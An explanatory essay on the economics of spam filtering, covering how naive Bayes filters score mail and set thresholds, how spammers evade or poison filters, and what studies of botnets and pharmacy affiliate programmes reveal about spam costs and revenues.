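# Why learned filters degrade when evading them pays: the economics of spam detection

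## How a spam filter learns, and who wants to get past it

Email spam is unwanted bulk mail that its senders hope to profit from. A spam filter rejects each incoming message, moves it to the junk folder or delivers it to the inbox. Modern filters contain a classifier, a program that learns from past mail how spam differs from legitimate mail. Classifiers also read addresses for the postal service, but the people who write those addresses want them read correctly. Spammers lose money each time a filter classifies their mail correctly, so they study filters and change what they send. As a result, a classifier that did well when it was new does worse later, though email has stayed usable. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007), an account of Google's filtering, called the fight a success story of machine learning because the filter caught the overwhelming majority of spam and users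 rarely felt the need to check their junk folders. What spammers earn and what it costs them to get past a filter explain much of both the decay and the success.

### Why email attracts spam

The sender's mail program hands a message to a submission server. The message then passes through one or more transfer servers, often owned by companies that have no agreement with one another, until a delivery server puts it in the recipient's mailbox. The recipient has no say until it arrives. *Email Submission Operations* (Hutzler, Crocker and colleagues, 2007), a set of recommended practices for mail operators, traces the abuse of email to the same qualities that made it popular: nearly everybody has it, it is fast, it costs little, and strangers can write to each other without prior arrangement.

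The original design also did not check who the sender was. Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, still counted it among the core email specifications in 2026. In *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, a later version of the standard, Klensin (2008) concedes that SMTP mail is "inherently insecure" because even a fairly casual user can connect directly to a receiving server and write a message that seems to come from somebody else. Klensin also describes the old principle that servers should deliver whatever they can, regardless of content, and says it may no longer be practical now that unwanted bulk mail vastly exceeds wanted mail on many servers.

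Advertisers who use paper pay for printing and postage on every copy. At a public forum in 2003, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, observed that an additional spam message costs its sender little or nothing, and that recipients and internet providers bear most of the expense. Consumers could forward their spam to an FTC mailbox, which received an average of 10,000 messages a day in 2001, over 47,000 in 2002 and over 130,000 by the time of the forum.

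### From the Green Card advertisement to learned filters

Bulk advertising on computer networks began before anyone called it spam. *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam* (Hayes, 2003) recounts that in 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer to 600 users of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The company was immediately reprimanded, because government policy forbade commercial use. That policy lapsed in 1993. In January 1994, according to a timeline by the Internet Society (2017), somebody posted a religious warning to every discussion group on Usenet, then the main public forum of the internet. In April, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers in Phoenix, advertised their immigration services to some 6,000 Usenet groups under the heading "Green Card Lottery". Furious users went after the firm by email, fax and telephone, and it soon lost its internet access.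 The affair spread the word "spam", which comes from a Monty Python sketch in which a chorus of Vikings drowns out all conversation by singing it.

Usenet was an easy target because anyone could obtain the full list of groups. Email has no central directory, so spam spread there only once software could harvest addresses and mail them in bulk. The Internet Society dates the first hijacking of other people's mail servers to 1997. Brightmail, a company that sold filtering, estimated that spam made up over 40% of all email by the end of 2002, up from 8% in 2001. Hayes points out that such vendors had an interest in alarming figures, and that half the respondents in a survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project reported no spam in their work accounts.

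The first defence against spam was the hand-written rule. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules, and the early results were encouraging. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in a personal collection and wrongly caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more real mail. According to an article by Gautham Koorma on the site 150sec, SpamAssassin, the most ambitious system of this type, checked each message against hundreds of rules and added up points for the matches. Adding more rules could not fix another weakness. In Hayes's example, a spammer can get round a rule against "inkjet" by writing "i-n-k-j-e-t", while a friend asking for advice about an inkjet printer may have trouble getting through.

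In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected that rules give a yes or no without any degree of confidence, and that somebody has to keep rewriting them as junk mail changes. Their program instead learned from messages that users had already sorted. Besides words, it used clues such as the sender's type of domain (junk almost never came from universities), the hour of arrival and the share of symbols like "$" and "!" in the subject line. On a test set of 251 messages, adding these clues and some typical sales phrases raised the share of junk caught from 94.3% to 98.3%, and the program no longer blocked any legitimate mail. It did worse in a more realistic trial, where it trained on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year of mail and then sorted everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3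 of 177 legitimate ones, which were a forwarded piece of spam and two unimportant news items.

Few people took notice of statistical spam filters until Graham's essay. His filter, built from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, missed fewer than 5 spams per 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. The follow-up, *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003), reports 4 misses among about 1,750 spams in one month, and 5 false positives so far among about 7,740 legitimate messages. These figures come from the mailbox of one programmer, whose correspondence about programming languages looked nothing like a sales pitch. Graham also noted that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters.

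### How naive Bayes scores a message

Both programs used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. Training consists of counting. Suppose, in an invented example, that "pills" occurs in 200 of 4,000 spam messages and in 10 of 4,000 legitimate ones. The word is then 20 times as common in spam. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and this is the word's weight:

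weight of a word = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

Here P(word | spam) stands for the share of spam messages that contain the word. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the program can score a new message by adding up the weights of its words. In the form that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give it, the log-odds score is

score = ln [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + the sum of the weights

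The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and it is zero where spam and legitimate mail are equally common. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Take an invented message whose only informative words are "order", "cheap" and "pills", and a threshold of 2.0:

| Word | Times as common in spam as in legitimate mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 20 | +3.0 |
| cheap | 4.5 | +1.5 |
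| order | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| Log-odds score | | 5.0 |

A score of 5.0 means odds of about 148 to 1 that the message is spam. The score is 3.0 above the threshold, so the filter blocks the message.

Words that are rarer in spam than in legitimate mail have negative weights, so they lower a message's score. For Graham these included "though", "tonight" and "apparently". One spam got through his filter because it happened to mention the programming languages Perl and Python and a friend's name, Morris. Such words lower the score by the same amount whether they are in a message by chance or by design.

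The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. In Graham's data, a message containing "sex" had a 97% probability of being spam and one containing "sexy" had a 99% probability, and the formula gave a message containing both 99.97%. This overstates the evidence when the two words often appear together. Sahami and colleagues did not believe their own program's probabilities were very accurate. The inaccuracy matters less for sorting mail, because a score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

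### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A filter can treat a legitimate message as spam, which is a false positive, or let a spam message through, which is missed spam. The two rarely do equal harm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule that minimises the expected harm is to block a message when its score exceeds

threshold = ln (cost of a false positive / cost of a missed spam)

A threshold of 2.0 therefore suits a user for whom losing a real message is about 7.4 times as bad as seeing a spam message. Graham thought it was about ten times as bad for most people, which gives a threshold of 2.3. He blocked mail at a spam probability of 90%, which corresponds to 2.2. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9%, or about 6.9. At that setting, the invented pill advertisement, which scored 5.0, would reach the inbox.

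A second invented message, from a pharmacy, contains "pills" (+3.0), "order" (+0.5) and "prescription" (−2.0), for a score of 1.5. A threshold of 2.0 separates it from the advertisement. If the operator lowers the threshold to 1.0 to catch more spam, the filter also blocks the pharmacy's message. Raising it to 6.0 to protect that message lets the advertisement through. With fixed weights, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error risks more of the other.

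Graham considered the exact threshold unimportant because few messages scored near the middle. That was true of mail in 2002, but there is no reason to expect it to last. A spammer who wants to spend as little as possible on disguise will stop as soon as the message scores below the threshold, so the scores of disguised spam should cluster near the threshold, where the pharmacy's message also lies.

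### The other layers of a filter

A modern filter uses other evidence besides the wording of a message. Sender reputation is a record of how much spam has come from a given server or domain before. Authentication tests whether a message comes from the domain in its "From" line. Portland State University's *Email Security* explains that this is the address the reader sees. The filter also compares the web addresses in a message with lists of sites that earlier spam has advertised. Users supply fresh examples of both kinds of mail when they click "report spam" or "not spam". SpamNet, a service that pooled such reports, already had more than 300,000 members in 2003, according to Hayes.

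### Who sends spam, and two ways to attack a filter

"The spammers are businessmen", Graham wrote, and they specialise. The merchant sells goods such as pills or counterfeit watches, takes the payment and ships the order. An affiliate advertises for the merchant and earns a commission on each sale, so if the messages land in the junk folder, the affiliate has paid for the mailing and earns nothing. Much spam is sent through botnets, which are networks of infected computers, each controlled by one operator. The operator can send spam through the botnet or rent it to others, who gain thousands of sending addresses that belong to innocent people. Phishers pose as a bank or another trusted organisation to obtain passwords or card numbers, and make their money from the accounts these open rather than from selling goods. One person may play several of these roles, and "spammer" covers anyone who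 sends the messages.

All of them gain when a filter fails, and they can make it fail in two ways. Evasion means changing a message, or the way it is sent, so that an already trained filter lets it through. The spammer leaves the weights alone and looks for a version of the advertisement that scores below 2.0. Poisoning means corrupting the data or user reports from which the filter learns, so that it learns the wrong weights. A spammer might fill messages with words like "meeting" and "invoice", expecting recipients to report the messages as spam. The next training raises the weights of those words, and real invoices start to land in the junk folder. Koorma describes experiments from 2008 in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source filter, until its users would have had to search the junk folder for real mail or switch the filter off.

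### The assumption that spam breaks

Dalvi and colleagues observe that nearly all learning algorithms assume that what the algorithm's user does has no effect on how the data is produced. For a spam filter, this would mean that spam contains the same mix of words after the filter is deployed as it did in the training examples.

The vocabulary of ordinary mail shifts with the seasons or the news, and a classifier that keeps learning from recent messages can follow it. Researchers call this concept drift and have methods for dealing with it. Those methods assume that the change does not depend on the classifier, which is true when people write about Christmas in December but not when spammers change their wording to get past a filter. If the filter gives the word "pills" a weight of +3.0, that weight gives a spammer a reason to stop using the word.

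Graham saw the problem but remained hopeful. He argued that spammers can get around any other barrier, but they have to deliver their message, and a filter that reads it can keep learning whatever new spellings they adopt. Two years later, Dalvi and colleagues reported that spammers had soon learned to fool naive Bayes by inserting innocent words and breaking up incriminating ones, so reading the message was not enough. Graham's other point, that disguise weakens a sales pitch, still stands. Dalvi and colleagues build the same limit into their model, where the spammer alters a message only if the alteration costs less than getting past the filter is worth. The invented advertisement has to lose 3.0 points of its score to reach the inbox, and a spammer will go to that trouble only if a delivered message brings in enough money.

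## What a spam campaign costs and what it earns

A spammer sends N messages at a cost of k each. A share d of them, the inbox rate, reaches an inbox. A share r of the messages that arrive there, the conversion rate, leads to a sale or a victim, and each of these leaves the spammer a margin of m. If F stands for fixed costs, such as a web address and the time it takes to write the advertisement, then

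profit = N × (d × r × m − k) − F

The product d × r × m is the average income from one sent message. While it exceeds k, every extra message adds to the profit, so the spammer does best to send as many as possible. Once it falls below k, a bigger mailing only loses more. Leaving F aside, income equals cost at the break-even inbox rate:

break-even inbox rate = k / (r × m)

Take an invented campaign in which sending costs $30 per million messages, one inbox message in 25,000 leads to a sale, and a sale leaves the spammer $50. A message in an inbox then earns a fifth of a cent on average, and the break-even inbox rate is 1.5%. A filter that stops 98% of these messages leaves the campaign profitable, while one that stops 99% makes it lose money. For 100 million messages the accounts look like this:

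| Inbox rate | Sales | Income | Cost of sending | Profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | $1,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| 1.5% | 60 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 5% | 200 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |

Suppose a filter holds the spammer to 0.5%, and a new disguise would raise that to 5%. The extra income is the value of evasion:

value of evasion = N × (increase in d) × r × m = 100 million × 4.5% × $0.002 = $9,000

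A spammer who has already paid for the mailing would spend up to $9,000 on the disguise. One who could still cancel the mailing would spend at most $7,000, because cancelling would lose nothing. The disguise may also make the pitch less persuasive, as Graham expected. If it puts off half the buyers, income at 5% falls to $5,000 and the value of evasion falls to $4,000.

Suppose a phisher sends the same mailing through the same filter but makes $2,000 from each victim instead of $50. With the conversion rate unchanged, the break-even inbox rate drops below 0.04% and the value of evasion rises to $360,000. The classifier's weights and threshold are the same in both cases, but the phisher can afford to spend 40 times as much on getting past it. A filter's robustness therefore depends on how much evading it is worth, which its accuracy on last year's mail does not measure.

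### What 350 million messages sold

Outsiders can estimate the cost of sending spam and the margin on a sale from the prices and commissions that spammers advertise. The conversion rate is harder to estimate because it depends on what millions of recipients do. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (*Spamalytics*, 2008) knew of no well-documented measurement of it, and concluded that the best way to measure spam was to be a spammer. They did this without sending any extra spam, by infiltrating the Storm botnet.

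Storm had a few master servers that issued orders, infected computers called workers that sent the spam, and infected computers called proxies that relayed messages between the servers and the workers. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies. When orders for a mailing passed through these machines, the researchers' software replaced the links to the spammers' pharmacy with links to a copy that the researchers ran. Visitors could fill a shopping cart there, but the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted each click on the button as a sale. They also added their own test addresses to the mailing lists to see what filters did with the messages.

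Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers received orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. Real users visited the shop 10,522 times, and 28 people tried to buy. This works out to one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages sent, a rate that reflects both how many messages reached inboxes and how many recipients then tried to buy.

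Kanich and colleagues could not separate the two, because they did not know what filters most recipients had. They did have test accounts, where about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, fewer than 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through 131 in 100,000. All these rates are far below the invented campaign's 1.5%. But the researchers saw many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence, which may well have supplied a good part of the sales. If one inbox message in 25,000 led to a sale, as in the invented campaign, Storm's overall inbox rate must have been about 0.2%.

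The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,731.88, and all but one contained a product for "male enhancement". Because their proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's workers, the researchers estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. At the higher rate, it would bring in $3.5 million over a full year. Press reports had quoted an IBM researcher as saying that Storm's spam earned millions every day.

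Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. Chance also matters with a count as small as 28, which would fit a long-run average of anywhere from about 19 to 40 sales. Nobody actually paid, so some of the 28 would-be buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards declined.

The same study followed two mailings that offered a free electronic greeting card to get recipients to install Storm. The researchers substituted a harmless program, which people ran 541 times for about 124 million messages, or roughly once per 229,000. Per message, recipients ran the program more than 50 times as often as they bought the pills, but each success would have given the spammer only one more infected computer. In 2010, infected computers sold for between 1 and 13 cents each.

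### What sending cost

That market price comes from *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, which used data from the sellers' side of the business. The Cutwail botnet sent, by one estimate, 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. In August 2010 the researchers persuaded hosting companies to shut down more than 20 of its control servers, and obtained the contents of 16 servers. They also had a copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where spammers traded.

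The servers held records of 1.7 trillion attempted messages since June 2009. Mail servers accepted 30.3% of them, before any sorting into inbox and junk folder. More than half of the failures were due to nonexistent addresses, and 17% to blacklists, which are shared lists of machines known to send spam. Three quarters of the bots were on at least one blacklist within six hours of coming online. Forum members reported that a botnet could lose half its machines in a day, so its operators had to keep buying new ones. Stone-Gross and colleagues put this recurring expense at $1,500 to $15,000 for Cutwail.

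On the forum, a million email addresses cost $25 to $50. Addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half the normal rate, which the researchers attribute to the better filters there. If they are right, spammers paid less for these addresses because their messages were less likely to reach the inbox.

Customers paid $100 to $500 per million messages. For larger campaigns, they could rent the Cutwail botnet for $10,000 a month and send 100 million messages a day, or about $3.30 per million at full use. The rental included software that tested each draft against a copy of SpamAssassin, so the customer could adjust it until it passed. Evading a filter that anyone could download took little more than the customer's time.

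In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Rao and Reiley compare spam with postal mail and display advertising by asking how many recipients must buy before an advertisement pays for itself. They use two prices for spam, $6 per million messages ($30 for five million) and about $33 per million. The higher price assumes that $10,000 a month buys 10 million messages a day, a tenth of the capacity offered on Spamdot.biz. The choice of price changes the break-even point a good deal, as the next table shows. The table assumes a margin of $50 per sale and counts sales per message sent. Its postal costs come from the Storm study by Kanich and colleagues, and its display advertising price is invented.

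| Way of advertising | Cost per million | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Postal mail | $250,000 to $1,000,000 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 |
| Display advertisement at $2 per thousand views | $2,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Spam, small orders on the forum, 2010 | $100 to $500 | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Spam, retail estimate in the Storm study, 2008 | just under $80 | about 1 in 625,000 |
| Spam, Rao and Reiley's higher price | $33 | 1 in 1.5 million |
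| Spam, Rao and Reiley's lower price | $6 | 1 in 8.3 million |
| Spam, rented botnet at full use, 2010 | $3.30 | 1 in 15 million |

Even at the highest spam price in the table, $500 per million messages, postal advertisers need 500 to 2,000 times as many buyers per message as spammers do. This is why a spammer can stay in business even when almost everyone ignores the offer.

Storm sold to one recipient in 12.4 million, which is enough to cover the delivery cost only in the last row. At $50 each, its 28 sales were worth $1,400 to the sender. Delivery would have cost about $11,500 at $33 per million messages and about $2,100 at $6 per million. Renting at full capacity would have cost roughly $1,150, leaving a profit of about $250. The count of 28 is uncertain enough that this profit could easily be a loss. The loss at $33 per million is much less in doubt, because the spammer would have needed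 about 230 sales to break even.

Yet Storm went on sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators were advertising on their own account, because the pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of mail domains as the greeting cards that spread Storm, which only the operators had a reason to send. An owner pays very little for one more message, so most of the expense in the profit formula moves from k to F, which the researchers guessed was about the pay of two or three good programmers. Almost any inbox rate then makes a single message worth sending, and a filter hurts the owner by reducing total income until it no longer covers the botnet's upkeep.

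### What the shops took in

A campaign's accounts show only what one sender earned. To find the whole trade's revenue, researchers had to look at the merchants, whose affiliate programmes typically paid a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale.

In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated how many orders online shops received by placing their own orders and comparing the order numbers. Many shops number their orders consecutively, so if a purchase on Monday gets the number 5,000 and one on Tuesday gets 5,900, 899 other orders came in between. The researchers made 202 purchases from seven pharmacy programmes and three sellers of counterfeit software, and took another 122 order numbers from a forum where affiliates complained about late payments. To rule out that the numbers were based on the time of purchase, they placed orders seconds apart and usually got consecutive numbers.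 The order numbers of one programme, Rx-Promotion, increased in steps of two, so they halved its total.

In early 2011 the pharmacies received over 82,000 orders a month and the software shops over 37,000. These counts are upper limits, because they come from order numbers, which the shops assigned before the bank approved the payment. If every customer had bought the cheapest popular item, the ten programmes would have taken in about $5.3 million a month. Weighting prices by what customers chose gives about $9.8 million, including $2.4 million for EvaPharmacy, the largest programme.

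EvaPharmacy stored its product pictures on hacked servers, and the owner of one server shared its logs. The logs recorded the pages visitors viewed and the products they added to their carts. People in the United States made 54% of the visits and 76% of the cart additions, compared with about 4% and 1% for people in the Philippines. So the conversion rate depends heavily on where recipients live, and a spammer with a good list of American addresses can stay profitable at a lower inbox rate than one who mails addresses worldwide.

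The merchants' own business records then became public. After the owners of rival pharmacy programmes fell out, people broke into the systems on both sides and somebody leaked the data. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues (*PharmaLeaks*) checked whether the records were genuine by looking for their own earlier test purchases, and found every one with the correct details.

| Programme | Period | Affiliates | Paid orders | Revenue |
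|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlavMed | January 2007 to April 2010 | 1,759 | 699,516 | $81 million |
| SpamIt | June 2007 to April 2010 | 484 | 704,169 | $92 million |
| RX-Promotion | October 2009 to December 2010 | 415 | 71,294 | $12 million |

Only part of this income came from email. GlavMed and SpamIt had the same owners, but GlavMed's affiliates mostly attracted customers by manipulating search results, while SpamIt catered to a select group who used email and other kinds of spam. The figures for RX-Promotion cover only customers in the United States.

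The ledgers made it possible to test the order-number method. The method counted abandoned and declined orders as sales, so the true number of sales was 8% to 35% lower than it had estimated. But the average order was about $115 for GlavMed and $135 for SpamIt, more than the $100 assumed in earlier work. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so revenue estimates based on $100 per order were within 13% of actual revenue. SpamIt paid its affiliates 40%, or $54 on an average order, so a margin of $50 per sale is realistic for the time.

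McCoy and colleagues also found that customers came back, which the Storm experiment could not have shown. Repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's, which is hard to reconcile with the popular belief that such shops take the money and send nothing. If Storm's 28 buyers had returned at SpamIt's rate and the affiliate had earned commission each time, the income per million messages would have risen from about $4 to $6.50, just enough to cover Rao and Reiley's lower price for delivery. New customers also arrived at a steady rate of about 3,500 a week in each of the two large programmes. Krebs on Security (2012), the website of a journalist who took part in the research, reported that demand showed no sign of slowing.

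Profit is much smaller than revenue. The order-number study by Kanich and colleagues breaks down RX-Promotion's revenue over 27 days in mid-2010. Customers paid $609,000 by card and other electronic means. Refunds, disputed charges and payment processors' fees reduced this to about $489,000. Affiliates received around $219,000, and the programme kept $270,000, from which it had to buy and ship the drugs and pay its staff.

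Rao and Reiley estimate that spammers and the merchants behind them took in about $200 million a year worldwide, a hundredth of what they think spam cost everyone else. That fits the order-number study, whose ten programmes would have made nearly $120 million a year at the higher estimate. These prices and revenues date from 2008 to 2012, so a filter's operator today would have to put current figures into the formula.

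### Does easy entry eat up the profit?

If spam pays, more people will take it up. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies this reasoning to phishing and concludes that the average phisher earns very little. Its model comes from the economics of fishing grounds. The money that phishers can steal is a limited stock that takes time to recover, since a dollar stolen by one phisher is gone for the others, and victims become more careful. No phisher can keep others away from the stock, so newcomers arrive and existing phishers work longer hours until an average hour of phishing pays no more than an hour of the other work open to them.

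Suppose an hour of phishing earns $100 when almost nobody does it, and $1 less for every thousand hours that phishers collectively spend on it each year. Suppose also that they could earn $20 an hour doing something else.

| Who may phish, and what an hour of their time is worth | Hours a year | Stolen | Value of the time | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gang controls everything, $20 | 40,000 | $2.4 million | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
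| Anybody, $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Anybody, $10 | 90,000 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $0 |

With open entry, phishers work twice as much as a single gang would and steal a third less. In the last row, better tools or poorer recruits halve the cost of an hour's work, so there is more phishing and less money in it. Herley and Florêncio therefore read the growing volume of phishing as a sign of failure. On this argument, cheaper tools would raise the number of attacks and lower the average return. Examples of such tools range from one phisher's $60 software, mentioned in a 2006 newspaper story, to today's AI phishing kits.

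The authors compared this with public estimates of phishing losses and judged them up to fifty times too high. Surveys had found fewer victims than their margin of error, and nobody verified the losses respondents reported. PayPal's security chief had said in 2007 that phishing was not among the company's five largest threats of loss. According to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, the analysis implied that an average phisher made hundreds of dollars a year, not thousands.

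Kanich and colleagues objected that Herley and Florêncio relied on economic theory because they had no direct data. The pharmacy ledgers supply some data, though for a different trade. The theory predicts that income will equal costs, including the value of the spammers' time, which is compatible with revenues as large as the $185 million in sales. Individual affiliates' earnings are a better test of the theory than total sales.

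At a commission of 40%, GlavMed's 1,759 affiliates made about $5,500 a year on average and SpamIt's 484 made about $26,000, before advertising costs. These figures are rough because many affiliates were not active for the whole period. GlavMed was open to a wide range of advertisers, while SpamIt was more selective, and newcomers to its sister forum, Spamdot.biz, needed referrals from established members. The difference in earnings is what one would expect if open entry drives earnings down, though SpamIt's affiliates may also have had higher costs because they sent spam through botnets.

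Individual earnings differ enormously from the averages. McCoy and colleagues found advertisers with more than $10 million in sales, which would have earned them at least $3 million in commission. Herley and Florêncio allow for such differences by comparing phishing to a gold rush, where each prospector dreams of the best return and most get the average one. Such people may carry on even at a loss. Their model fits the pharmacies less well in another respect, because satisfied customers order again, so one affiliate's sale does not leave less for the others as a theft does. The steady stream of new customers also gives no sign that demand is running out.

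So the argument holds for the many small operators but fails for the few who own botnets, have good address lists or belong to closed circles. Somebody who barely earns a living from spam will give up when a filter lowers the inbox rate a little. Large senders have more to lose and can spread the cost of a new disguise over billions of messages.

### When replies cost more than messages

The profit formula treats sending as the main expense. That suits pill sales, where a website takes the order, but not frauds in which the spammer has to talk to every victim. In a typical case, a supposed Nigerian official offers a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment. Anyone who answers will need days or weeks of persuasion, and most will drop out before they send money.

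In 2012 Herley explained why many scam letters are so implausible. A believable letter would bring replies from sensible people, who would take up hours of the scammer's time and then become suspicious. A ridiculous one puts them off at the start, and those who still answer are the most likely to pay. Like the operator of a filter, the scammer must find a few worthwhile cases among many, and a person who replies but never pays is a false positive.

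Suppose that each reply costs the scammer $20 in labour and each victim pays $1,000. A believable letter brings 1,000 replies and 10 victims, so the scammer takes in $10,000, spends $20,000 and loses $10,000. An absurd letter sent to the same addresses brings 100 replies and 8 victims, so the scammer takes in $8,000, spends $2,000 and makes $6,000. A scammer in this position would lose money by sending a message that appeals to everyone, even if it passed the filter more easily.

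## What filtering costs the defender

In 2010 spammers paid between $3.30 and $500 to send a million messages. The provider, meaning the company that runs the recipient's mailbox, pays for the computer time to check each message and for engineers to build the filter and keep it current. Users bear most of the harm when the filter makes a mistake. The argument that defenders must lose in the end because spam is cheap to generate and expensive to detect mixes up these three expenses and the harm to users.

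The cost of checking mail rises with its volume, as the cost of sending it does, but better engineering can lower the cost of checking sharply. Google (2023) reported that RETVec, a new component that turns text into numbers, cut the Gmail classifier's use of machine-learning chips by 83%. The classifier also caught more spam, and its false positive rate fell by 19.4%.

A filter costs about the same to build however many mailboxes it protects. It also needs constant maintenance, because people or software must review what users report. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), a language model at Google was reviewing 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as before and helped block 20% more spam.

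Spam that gets past a filter can cost recipients far more than it costs the spammer to send. Rao and Reiley assume that a person needs five seconds to deal with a spam message and that an hour is worth $25, so each message costs about 3.5 cents. At that rate, a million spam messages in inboxes waste about $35,000 worth of time. They also assume that 1.2% of spam reaches an inbox, so a spammer has to send about 83 million messages to deliver a million, which costs about $275 with a rented botnet at full use.

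### Why a provider lets spam through

Suppose a provider receives a million messages, of which 800,000 are spam, and can choose among three thresholds. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Legitimate mail treated as spam | Spam missed | Legitimate messages lost | Spam in inboxes | Spam as a share of the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 2,000 | 3,200 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 200 | 24,000 | 10.7% |
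| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 80,000 | 28.6% |

A provider that can tolerate losing only one legitimate message in a thousand has to choose the middle row. Its classifier could stop most of the remaining 24,000 spam messages, but it would lose ten times as much legitimate mail. To reach an inbox, a spam message only has to look less suspicious than the most suspicious thousandth of legitimate mail.

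A catch rate means little without the base rate, the share of incoming mail that is spam. The filter in the middle row catches 97% of spam, yet more than a tenth of the inbox is spam, because incoming spam was four times as common as legitimate mail. If only 200,000 of the million messages were spam, the same threshold would let through 6,000 of them, which would make up 0.7% of the inbox. It would also lose 800 legitimate messages instead of 200.

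The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. If losing a legitimate message does $3.50 of harm on average, about 100 times the 3.5 cents it costs to delete a spam message, the best threshold is ln 100, or 4.6. If one phishing message in 25,000 causes a $2,000 loss, each one delivered does another 8 cents of expected harm, and the best threshold drops to about 3.4. Spammers have no comparable constraint, since a failed message costs them a tiny fraction of a cent.

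Gmail has done much better than the invented filter. Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, put the share of wanted mail sent to the spam folder at under 0.05%, and spam in the average inbox at under 0.1%. The first figure is a false positive rate, but the second is a share of the inbox, so it also depends on how much incoming mail is spam. If four in five incoming messages were spam, an inbox with 0.1% spam would mean that the filter missed about one spam message in 4,000.

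According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If it blocked exactly 99.9% of spam, about 10,000 messages a minute would get through, or 14 million a day. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, so the average user would see one spam message every seven months. But at one sale per 25,000 inbox messages, spammers as a group would still make about 580 sales a day.

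Published false positive rates are probably lower than the true rates. Users can report spam that reaches the inbox, but they won't notice a real message in the junk folder unless they look there, and Gmail's users rarely felt the need to.

### What the 100:1 ratio measures

Against the $200 million a year that spam brings in, Rao and Reiley set a cost of almost $20 billion to American firms and consumers, which gives their ratio of about 100 to 1. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British website critical of unsolicited advertising, reconstructed the larger part of the cost from the paper's assumptions. Spammers send 90 billion messages a day, 1.2% of them reach inboxes, and each takes five seconds of somebody's time at $25 an hour:

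90 billion × 365 × 1.2% × 5 seconds × $25 per hour = $13.7 billion

The remaining $6.5 billion pays for filtering software, the staff who install and maintain it, and extra servers. This figure is based on earlier work by the firm Ferris Research. The paper also gives a range of $14 billion to $18 billion for users' costs, according to a news article reproduced on dotat.at, *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. The upper end would raise the ratio to about 120 to 1.

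The assumptions allow a much wider range than that. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans reports that other people he asked spent closer to one second than five on a spam message. Stop Junk Mail objects that the calculation treats all the world's spam as a cost to people in the United States. The paper is inconsistent about whose costs it counts. Its abstract refers to American firms and consumers, but in a passage that the *New Statesman* quoted in August 2012, Rao and Reiley call the $20 billion a worldwide total. If it is, $25 an hour is too high a wage.

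The next table tries out some of these changes. The last three rows contain invented assumptions about inbox rates or about where spam goes.

| Assumptions | Users' time | With $6.5 billion for technology | Ratio to $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $13.7 billion | $20.2 billion | 101 |
| One second per message | $2.7 billion | $9.2 billion | 46 |
| Half as much spam reaches inboxes | $6.8 billion | $13.3 billion | 67 |
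| Americans receive a quarter of the spam | $3.4 billion | $9.9 billion | 50 |
| A quarter of the spam, one second each | $0.7 billion | $7.2 billion | 36 |

The gap between harm and gain is still large in the last row, but nearly all of it comes from the technology bill, which Gans called a guess. The revenue figure is also uncertain. Gans and the *New Statesman* both put it at $300 million in August 2012, which would lower the published ratio to 67.

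Stop Junk Mail also calculated that the average American internet user would receive 4.4 spam messages a day and spend 22 seconds deleting them, and argued that nobody would have earned 15 cents in that time. This is a fair objection to treating the $13.7 billion as lost output, but people value their free time even when nobody pays them for it. Leaving out false positives, however, biases the estimate downward. It counts only the time spent deleting spam, although Rao and Reiley list missed important messages among the harms of spam.

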